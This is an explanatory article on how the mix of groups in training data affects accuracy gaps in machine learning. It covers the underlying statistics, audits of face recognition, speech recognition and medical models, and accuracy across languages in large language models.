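# Training-data composition and accuracy gaps between groups in machine learning

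## How the mix of training data can affect accuracy for a group

Machine learning builds a computer program from examples instead of written rules. Each example pairs an input, such as a chest X-ray, with a label, which is the answer the program should give, such as "enlarged heart" or "normal". The examples together are the training set, and the finished program is a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers come close to the labels. People then use the model on cases that were not in the training set.

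Training sets rarely contain different groups of people in equal numbers. A group is a part of the population that shares a trait, such as sex, skin tone, language or hospital, and for which an evaluator measures accuracy separately. A group's share, often written α, is the fraction of the training set that comes from it. Its population share, γ, is the fraction of the people the model will serve who belong to it. The two can differ widely. For example, a group might supply 5% of the training scans from a hospital's archive but make up 20% of the patients at the clinic that later uses the model. Group error is the model's average error on one group, and an accuracy gap is the difference between two groups in accuracy or another stated measure.

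Models are often less accurate for groups that make up a small share of the training data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, called this pattern "representation disparity" and pointed to examples in speech recognition, face recognition and video captioning. But the pattern has exceptions. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied one group's share from 0% to 100% while holding the total amount of data fixed. Their chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when trained on no older patients as when trained only on older patients. But their skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one data source when trained without any images from that source.

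### What an average conceals

The standard way to train a model, called empirical risk minimisation, is to choose the model with the lowest average error over all the training examples. Every example counts equally, so a group affects the average in proportion to its share of the examples. If one group supplies 90% of the examples and another 10%, cutting the large group's error by one point lowers the average as much as cutting the small group's by nine.

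The error over everybody a model serves has the same form, with population shares as the weights. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write it for groups that do not overlap and together make up the whole population:

overall error = γ₁ × (error on group 1) + γ₂ × (error on group 2) + …

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time for one group, which makes up 90% of its users, and 70% of the time for the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%, which is close to the larger group's accuracy even though the model is wrong 30% of the time for the smaller group. If accuracy for the smaller group fell to 50%, the same as random guessing on a yes-or-no question, overall accuracy would still be 90.5%.

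Reporting accuracy by group reveals such a gap only if someone has chosen the groups between which accuracy differs. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts in a set of 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by the recorded information about patients and images, and from 0.61 to 0.90 across groups that an algorithm found by sorting the images by the model's internal features. Any method that divides data into many clusters will produce a few with low accuracy by chance, but many of the clusters in this study corresponded to something recognisable about the patients or how the images were taken.

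### One answer for groups that need different ones

A model can be less accurate for a small group when the groups need different predictions but the model can make only one. For example, a model might predict the same number θ for everyone when the true value is 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. If the error is the squared distance from the truth and the minority makes up a share α of the training data, the average training error is (1 − α)θ² + α(1 − θ)², which is smallest when θ = α. With a 90/10 mix, the best single prediction is 0.1, so the majority's error is 0.1² = 0.01 and the minority's is 0.9² = 0.81. With a 50/50 mix, the best prediction is 0.5 and both groups have an error of 0.25.

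| Minority's share of training data | Best single answer | Majority's error | Minority's error | Overall error when 10% of users are in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The result of this calculation depends on the mix of the training data, not its size. A million examples at 90/10 give the same 0.1 as a hundred do. Changing the mix from 90/10 to 50/50 lowers the minority's error by 0.56 and raises the majority's by 0.24, so for a population that is still nine-tenths majority, the overall error nearly triples. Whether 50/50 is the better mix depends on how much weight one gives to the worst-served group, which the calculation does not determine.

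Hashimoto and colleagues used almost the same set-up, with groups at −1 and 1, to study what happens when poorly served users leave and the next model trains on those who remain. They also noticed that the result depends heavily on the measure of error. With absolute instead of squared distance, the best answer is the larger group's value, however small its majority. In the 0/1 example the answer would be 0 at both 51/49 and 90/10, so raising the minority's share from 10% to 49% would not reduce the model's error for the minority.

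Real models take inputs, so they can fit different groups at once. Fitting one group can still reduce accuracy for another if the same input calls for different answers in different groups and nothing in the input reveals the group. This can also happen if the model is too simple to hold both rules, as when a straight line has to fit two groups that lie on different parts of a curve. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) point out in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that a group can be a small minority of the training set without losing accuracy as a result, if one rule is right for every group and the inputs are informative enough.

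### Too few examples to learn a separate rule

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, give an identity that connects the compromise to its opposite. For an input x, a label y and a group a:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The best prediction for an image is an average of the best predictions for each group, weighted by the probability that the image comes from that group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the weights are the groups' shares, the same for everyone. This is what happens in the 0/1 example, where the prediction is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If the image clearly reveals the group, the weight on that group approaches 1, and the prediction approaches the best one for that group. Images vary widely in how much they reveal. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patients' sex,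 which they did almost perfectly from chest X-rays but only weakly from photographs of the retina.

So a model that can tell the groups apart doesn't have to compromise between them. It does need enough examples to learn each group's rule, and only a group's own examples help with the part of the rule specific to that group. Suppose the model in the 0/1 example is given each person's group and outputs one number per group. If individual examples vary around their group's true value with a variance of 1, the average of n examples has an expected squared error of 1/n. With 100 examples at a 90/10 mix, the error is 1/90, or about 0.011, for the majority and 1/10 for the minority. With 10,000 examples at the same mix, the errors are about 0.0001 and 0.001, so the gap nearly disappears. More data at the same mix therefore shrinks the gap caused by having few minority examples, but not the gap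 caused by the compromise in the single-answer model.

Most models fall somewhere between using one rule for all groups and using a separate rule for each. Rolf and colleagues analyze a linear model in which two groups have the same slopes but different baselines. Examples from both groups help to estimate the slopes, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its baseline. Consistent with this, when they added group membership to the model's inputs in experiments, groups with small shares could lose more accuracy as their shares shrank. Statisticians call this tension the problem of pooling. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a group's value is a common value plus a departure, θᵣ = θ₀ + δᵣ. Setting every departure to zero pools all the data and biases the estimate for an unusual group. Leaving the departures unrestricted amounts to fitting separate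 models, which makes the estimates for small groups unstable.

The remedies therefore conflict. When a model is too rigid to fit all groups well, Petersen and colleagues recommend a more flexible model, separate models for each group, or extra inputs that account for the difference between groups. When a flexible model has too few examples of a group, they recommend more examples from that group or a less flexible model. Mistaking one situation for the other could widen the gap. Even a sufficiently flexible model may not learn the best rule for everyone, because training to minimize average error still gives priority to the majority. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray classifiers that were very probably flexible enough to serve both sexes well, but did worse on whichever sex was in the minority than classifiers trained on that sex alone.

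### Gaps that more of the same data will not close

Some gaps have little to do with either mechanism. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

group error = noise + bias + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one. The minority's 0.81 in the single-answer example is all bias. Variance is the error that comes from having drawn one training set rather than another, and it increases when a group has few examples. Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, because the inputs do not determine the answer. The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. More examples reduce variance but not noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, closing the gap requires measuring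 new variables or making the predictions worse than the best available.

Noise can differ between groups because the task is harder in one group or because the measurements are poorer. Petersen and colleagues mention hormone levels, which fluctuate more in women and matter for many diagnoses. Without hormone measurements, those diagnoses are harder to predict in women. As for poorer measurements, breast tissue obscures part of the chest in a frontal X-ray, and ultrasound images of obese patients are lower quality. Adding more X-rays of the same kind to the training data does not remove the obstruction.

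In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model, with unlimited and representative data, will generally perform differently across groups that differ in their mix of cases. For example, if everyone in one group has either a 5% or a 95% risk of a disease, and everyone in another has a 40% risk, a model that knows each person's exact risk and predicts the more likely outcome will be wrong about 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. Collecting data on more people from the second group would not reduce its error rate, but a test that separated its high-risk members from the rest would.

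Wrong labels are a separate problem. If the errors are random within a group, a model can still learn the right rule, but it needs more examples, and a test set with the same errors will understate its accuracy. If the errors are systematic, the model learns them, and they will not show up on a test set labeled the same way. Petersen and colleagues describe a commercial algorithm that used past health-care costs as a stand-in for health-care needs. Because racial groups differ in their access to care, cost was a biased measure of need, and the model reproduced the bias.

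How much bad labels reduce a group's accuracy depends on how easily the model can distinguish that group from others. For eleven combinations of dataset and trait, Jones and Glocker relabelled a random quarter of one group's positive cases as negative, trained disease classifiers on the result, and tested them on clean labels. Where the images revealed little about group membership, the classifiers lost no significant accuracy, because they could learn the right rule for both groups from the correctly labelled one. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy where the groups were easier to distinguish. In the combination where they were easiest to distinguish, the correctly labelled group also lost some accuracy. Jones and Glocker believe the model had learned separate rules for the two groups, which in effect left it with a smaller training set for each.

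### Measures of a gap

A model that answers yes or no usually produces a score first, and somebody sets a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Accuracy is the fraction of answers that are right. The missed-case rate, or false negative rate, is the fraction of people with the condition who get a no. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the fraction of people without it who get a yes. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC does not follow the weighted-sum formula for overall error, as Rolf and colleagues note, because it compares pairs of people who may belong to different groups.

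A model can be less accurate for a group on one measure and more accurate on another. The dementia model in *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* had a consistently high AUC across most groups. Yet it missed 11.4% of positive cases among men and 15.1% among women, and raised false alarms for 25.7% of men without the condition and 14.9% of women without it. Which sex it served worse depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found a similar pattern in a chest X-ray model whose AUC matched or exceeded radiologists' performance on three findings. The groups in which it missed disease most often tended to have the lowest false-alarm rates. Lowering the threshold for reporting disease reduces misses but increases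 false alarms, so a gap in one of the two rates may come from where the threshold falls among each group's scores, and need not mean that the model has learned less about one group.

A model can even score higher on a measure of accuracy for a group that is scarce in its training data. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that predicts which patients will still be using opioids long after surgery. Black patients made up under 5% of the sample, but the model's AUC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients. Its false-alarm rate was still higher for Black patients, possibly because more of them had the outcome (26% against 20%), which pushes scores up towards a fixed threshold. The difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant when Black patients were compared with White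 patients of similar age, health and circumstances, and much of the original gap reflected differences between the groups in these characteristics.

Accuracy is also hardest to measure for small groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, treats the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not the group's total size, as the effective sample for a gap in missed cases. If a test set contains 500 people from a group and 4% of them have the disease, the missed-case rate is based on only 20 people, and one more miss raises it by five percentage points. Ladhania and colleagues had the same problem with a second opioid model. Its AUC was 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, almost twice the first model's gap, but the plausible range for Black patients was 0.59 to 0.82, so the difference could have been due to chance.

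## Audits of face recognition, speech recognition and medical systems

An auditor runs a finished system on examples with known answers and compares its errors across groups. This requires only the system's answers, so outsiders can test products that companies sell as closed services. An audit can show that a system makes more mistakes for one group, and a later audit can show whether the gap has closed. Audits rarely show why the gap arose, because the auditor usually does not know what share of the training data came from each group, and groups also differ in image quality, disease rates and recording conditions.

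### Gender Shades and its repeat

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services that label the face in a photograph as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ (*Gender Shades*, 2018). Because people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-step Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers counted the first three steps as lighter and the last three as darker.

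| Error rate | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by sex or skin color alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Face++ made hardly any errors on darker-skinned men, so dark skin alone cannot explain its errors.

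Differences in photograph quality could also have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent poses and lighting and included people with both lighter and darker skin. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% at Microsoft, 33.1% at IBM and 36.0% at Face++, and none of the services mislabelled any lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could still be around 10%. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by differences between parliaments' photographers. The same camera and lights may still have recorded less detail in darker faces, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin.

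Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in the vendors' training data. They could not check this because none of the companies described the training data in their documentation. The figures of 79.6% and 86.2% describe public test sets, so they are at most a hint about the training sets.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's error rate was 31.37% for darker-skinned women and 8.66% overall, while Kairos's was 22.50% for darker-skinned women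 and 6.60% overall.

This repeat audit is closer to an experiment than a single audit is. The faces and the scoring were the same both times, so the fall in error must come from changes in the systems. If the original gap had been noise, meaning that the portraits of darker-skinned women held too little information, new software could not have cut the error so far. Most of the 2017 gap was therefore avoidable with the same photographs.

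The results for Amazon and Kairos are consistent with another causal claim, that public naming prompted the three companies to act. Amazon and Kairos had not been publicly named, and they still had large gaps in 2018. But Raji and Buolamwini measured each of them only once, so it is unknown whether their error rates were also falling from a higher starting point.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of training-data composition. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training data and improved its classifier, and either change could have reduced the error. A company could also have reduced errors for women by changing its threshold for answering "male". In 2017, Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, as one would expect from a threshold set too far towards "male", and shifting it would have helped women without any new data. IBM's results look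 less like a threshold problem, because its confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned faces but often lower for darker-skinned women. No other service returned confidence scores.

Once the portraits were public, a company could check a new version of its system against them before release, so a fall in error on these 1,270 faces may overstate the improvement on other faces. Attributing a gap to a group's share of the training set requires training models that differ only in that share, as researchers have done with systems they control.

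### Face recognition

Face recognition algorithms check whether two photographs show the same person, which is a different task from labelling a face as male or female. The algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, computes how similar the lists are, and reports a match if the similarity score passes a threshold. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

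In a 2019 study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, submitted by nearly 100 developers, on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups. Many produced far more false positives for Asian faces than for White ones, but some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap when comparing one photograph with another. NIST said that training data might explain this, but that it had not investigated cause and effect. Developers in different countries also differ in ways other than the faces they train on, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

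NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated in March 2025, reports false negatives and false positives separately because they tend to have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, and are more common when dark skin is under-exposed or the camera is not adjusted for very tall or very short people. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST says one possible reason is that a group is scarce in the training data, which can shift its similarity scores upwards.

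The kind of error that differs between groups is a clue to the remedy. If a face recognition system often fails to match people from one group with their own photographs, the camera is the first thing to examine. If it often confuses members of a group with one another in good photographs, the training data is a more likely cause.

NIST measures false positives with pairs of high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, but the rates for particular groups can be far from that figure. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) gave one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. At a single threshold, its false match rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on where the men were born, a fifteenfold difference. Grother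 also said that searches with a recent leading algorithm succeed every time if the photographs are good and not too old and the person is in the database. Both findings can be true because finding a person who is in the database is a different ability from rejecting a stranger who looks similar.

Searching a database is harder than comparing two photographs, because a person who is not enrolled must score below the match threshold against everyone who is. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes a test of such searches. NIST uses 858,098 photographs from application offices to search a database, or gallery, of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults. It divides people into eight groups by sex and by region of birth, with four regions. Country of birth stands in for ethnicity because NIST has no finer records,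 and NIST chose countries with little recent migration from other continents.

NIST highlights examples of false-positive rates that are higher than those for women born in Eastern Europe. One rate is about 200 times as high for women born in East Asia, and another is about 19 times as high for women born in West Africa. In the example with the smallest gap, the rate is no more than three times as high.

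NIST warns that these ratios depend on both how well the algorithm tells members of a group apart and how many members of the group are in the gallery. The gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. In Grother's map for one algorithm, false matches occurred mostly between men from the same region. If that holds here, a search for an East Asian woman has about 3.4 times as many chances to falsely match someone similar as a search for an Eastern European woman. Dividing 200 by 3.4 leaves a difference of about sixtyfold per comparison.

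For West African women, the correction increases the ratio instead. The gallery has only 10,675 of them, so a rate 19 times as high per search implies one about 50 times as high per comparison. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the algorithm compares the search photograph with each gallery photograph in turn, which some algorithms do not do. Still, it shows that the make-up of the gallery alone could produce a threefold ratio but not a 200-fold one.

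Gaps of this size also occur in deployed systems. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the face search that UK police run on the Police National Database. Quinn reported in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the false-positive rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the rate was particularly high for Black women.

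The figures come from searches at a lower match setting, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. A lower threshold produces more false positives for everyone, but the increase is not equal across groups. Systems normally apply one threshold to every search because they cannot adjust it for the person in the photograph. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias". A small test can miss a sizeable gap, so the strength of that assurance depends on how many searches the test included.

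An audit also helps only the people who see its results. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

### Speech recognition

Auditors usually measure speech recognition systems by word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested the services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers from five US cities. They matched the recordings for the speakers' age and sex. All five services did worse for Black speakers, with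 an average word error rate of 0.35 against 0.19 for White speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then tried to find which part of the systems caused the gap. Speech recognisers at the time had an acoustic model, which identifies the sounds in a recording, and a language model, which estimates which word sequences are likely. If unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary were the cause, the gap should shrink when Black and White speakers say the same words. The researchers compared identical phrases from the interviews and found an equally large gap, which suggested that the acoustic model was responsible. They recommended training on more African American speech.

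Comparing identical phrases spoken by Black and White speakers narrows down the cause more than an overall error rate can, and an auditor can do it without access to the product's internals. But it doesn't rule out differences in recording conditions. The interviews with Black and White speakers came from separate collections, recorded in different places, and background noise or a poorer microphone would also cause errors in the acoustic model. Even if the fault is in the acoustic model, the comparison doesn't show what caused it. Having too few Black speakers in the training data would produce this pattern, and so might a design that handles variation in pronunciation poorly.

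### Medical systems

Researchers often audit medical models they built themselves, so they know the training mix. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, trained a model on the diagnoses and prescriptions of patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It estimates who will develop pancreatic cancer, so doctors can offer screening to the few people at highest risk. The training and development data covered 210,848 patients, of whom 18,126 had the cancer, and the researchers tested the model on 987,693 other patients, of whom 1,300 had it.

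For cancer within 12 months, the AUC was 0.901 for White patients (uncertainty range 0.897 to 0.904) and 0.870 for Black patients (0.860 to 0.880), and the ranges do not overlap. Zheng and colleagues consider it plausible that the gap arises because the database has far more White patients, but they did not test this by retraining the model on a different mix of patients.

The study's figures give reason to doubt that a shortage of cancer cases is enough to lower the AUC. Women accounted for only 505 of the cancer cases in the development data, or 2.8%, yet the AUC was 0.900 for women and 0.892 for men. Black patients accounted for 3,038 cases, about six times as many as women, and made up a slightly larger proportion of the cancer cases than of the patients without cancer. If a shortage of cases were enough, the AUC should have been lower for women than for Black patients.

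The result for women is less certain than it looks, because the test set included only 45 women with the cancer. The results also depend on the measure. Among the 1,000 patients the model ranked highest, Zheng and colleagues compared the number of cancers with the number expected from age and sex alone. By that measure, the model did better for men than for women, and better for White patients than for Black patients.

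Other explanations for the racial gap remain possible. Zheng and colleagues point out that income and insurance affect how much care people receive, and so what their records contain. If Black patients' records were less complete, the model would have less information about each of them, no matter how many it trained on.

Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, compared nine models from a competition to score lung damage from COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The teams had used a variety of training data and methods, and all nine models were tested on the same 814 patients. Seven were less likely to detect moderate or severe disease in Black patients than in White patients, by more than the researchers' limit of 0.1. Seven also missed such disease more often in patients under 30 than in those aged 50 to 64. Eight matched the radiologists' scores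 less closely for patients aged 75 and over.

When models from separate teams fail for the same groups, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one team's method. It could be a gap common to their training sets or something about the patients and their X-rays, but the competition results don't show which. A third of all the patients had moderate or severe disease, and if that proportion held for the 137 Black patients, their detection rate would be based on only about 47 people. Drukker and colleagues also did not correct for the large number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that some of the gaps arose by chance.

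The ranking of the models depended on the measure. The winner was the only model with no statistically significant gap in agreement with the radiologists, but it disadvantaged three of twelve groups on each of the two other measures. The runner-up had one gap in agreement and no gap beyond the limit on the other two measures.

All these audits start from recorded groups. The enlarged-heart study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, also used an algorithm to form groups, and found that accuracy varied more across these than across the recorded ones. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the algorithm's 15 groups (the study's summary gives the upper figure as 0.90), and from 0.83 to 0.91 across sex, age and race. The study's recorded categories also include medical findings such as fluid in the lungs, across which accuracy varied more than across sex,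 age and race.

The spread is wider in part because the algorithm uses the model's own predictions to help sort the images. The group with an accuracy of 0.61 consists almost entirely of images in which the model predicted an enlarged heart. When a model predicts a condition for everyone in a group, its accuracy there equals the proportion who have the condition, which was about 61% in this group. The two next-lowest groups, at 0.76 and 0.77, also consisted largely of images with high scores. Accuracy in the other twelve groups ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, similar to the spread across age and race.

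The algorithm was more useful for finding missed cases. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Its accuracy for the group was still 0.89 because few people in it had the condition. The detection rate for men as a whole was 48%, so an audit by sex would not have found the problem.

The algorithm's groups differed most in how the X-ray was taken. In about 72% of the test images the beam passed from front to back, and in about 13% from back to front. The training images came from the same collection, so their mix was probably similar. The model nevertheless performed better on the back-to-front images, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.85 for the front-to-back ones. A front-to-back X-ray magnifies the outline of the heart, which makes an enlarged heart harder to recognise. An auditor who assumed from the gap alone that the worse-served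 group was scarce would have recommended collecting more front-to-back images, which the model already had in abundance.

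## Accuracy across languages in large language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers call this stage pretraining, and most of the documents come from the web. Auditors can make a fair estimate of how much of the training text is in each language, because researchers have sorted public web archives by language and published the counts. Auditors of face recognition or medical products seldom know how much training data came from each group.

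Languages are also unusual as groups because a sentence is nearly always enough to identify its language. A model therefore has little need to compromise between Finnish and Thai, as it might between two groups of patients whose scans look alike. For a language that is rare in the training data, the more likely problems are too few examples and too little model capacity.

### Shares of web text

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, sorted almost 100 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by language. They classified about 40% of the documents as English. The rest, after cleaning, became a collection of 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, the top fifteen languages account for 82% of the documents in that collection. Russian has the largest share, at 13.26%, and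 Standard Arabic is fifteenth, at 1.26%.

Differences in the amount of text are much larger for some other languages. In another web collection, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as much text as English, according to *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of how multilingual models improve with size and data.

A language's share of the web only roughly indicates its share of a model's training text. The Apertus developers kept the best 10% or 33% of documents in twenty languages with plentiful data and sampled documents in the other languages at random, which raised the scarcer languages' share. Most companies do not publish the mix of languages in their training text.

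### How closely accuracy follows share

Anthropic reports its Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in 42 languages. The table lists scores from Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page beside the shares from Apertus. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5 is a smaller, cheaper one.

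| Language | Share of non-English web documents | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 12.66% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| German | 9.36% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Spanish | 8.88% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Japanese | 8.23% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Indonesian | 2.04% | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Korean | 1.27% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| Arabic | 1.26% | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | below 1.26% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
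| Swahili | below 1.26% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | below 1.26% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

Chinese has ten times as many documents as Arabic, yet Fable 5.2 scores the same in both, and Haiku 5.5 differs by only 1.1 points. Scores fall in the languages with the fewest documents, and they fall much further for Haiku 5.5, the smaller model. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, since Anthropic leaves out of each score up to 1.7% of the questions, those that a safety filter blocked or the model didn't answer.

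A test of grammar covers far more languages. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in a pair are identical except that one contains an agreement error, as in "many details remains". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They sorted the languages by how many tokens each has in Common Crawl. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads text. These are the results for the largest version of Google's Gemma 4:

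| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Accuracy after pretraining | Accuracy after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 98.9% | 91.8% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 88.2% | 77.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 68.6% | 61.1% |

The relation between a language's share of the training data and accuracy is strong but far from linear. Accuracy falls by about one point from the first row to the second, then by about ten and twenty points over the next two steps. Share also predicts an individual language's accuracy much less well among the scarcest languages, where the standard deviation is 22 points, against 0.7 in the first row. Some of that spread is noise, because the scarce languages have fewer test sentences. The test also covers only agreement.

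The last column shows that the mix also matters in post-training, when developers tune a pretrained model to follow instructions, using examples that are mostly in well-supplied languages. Gemma 4, the worst affected of six model families, lost about 14% of its above-chance accuracy in the top row and about 40% in the bottom row. Because no developer had published its post-training recipe, Chen and Jumelet could not say which part of it caused the losses.

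Several languages depart from the trend. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) reports that three popular models, tested on comprehension in 12 languages, scored higher in several Romance languages, including some with fewer resources, than in English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which introduced the grammar test, reports that small models trained on a single language did significantly better than the large multilingual models on 14 of the 101 languages. The large models evidently did not make full use of the available text in those 14 languages.

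### What else differs between languages

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary from a sample of text, so common English words become single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in that sample are split into fragments. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared the same sentences in English and 19 African languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English, and Amharic needed 7.4 times as many. Because users pay by the token, the same content costs them more, and less of it fits in the model's context window.

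It is harder to establish whether fragmentation also makes answers worse. In *The Token Tax* (2025), Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on five school and professional subjects in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word, though only 12 of the 50 results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with accuracy 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower. But tokenizers fragment languages with little training text the most, and the study did not separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of scarce training text.

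Evaluators usually test languages with little training data using questions translated from English. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks, found that 56% of all dataset-language combinations were translated. A bad translation makes a question harder to answer, which exaggerates the accuracy gap with English. Penedo and colleagues found English words left in machine-translated tests, and only 84 of the 197 tests they tried in nine languages gave a usable signal. Translation can also hide a gap. A question written for Americans is about topics that English web pages cover well, so a model may answer it in Yoruba with knowledge it learned from English text, yet know little about what Yoruba speakers would ask.

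When a language has little training data, models can benefit from data in a related language that has more. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 2, produced better translations for languages with more training data and worse ones for linguistically distant languages, and that extra data helped the distant languages more. A related language can also cause errors. In *Left Behind* (2026), models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The worst-performing model, the only one designed for multilingual use, replied in a related but wrong language.

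Web text that software has labelled as a scarce language is often something else. Penedo and colleagues got the best results for a Swahili model by discarding almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili, starting with those whose labels the software was least confident about. A raw count can therefore overstate how much usable text a scarce language has.

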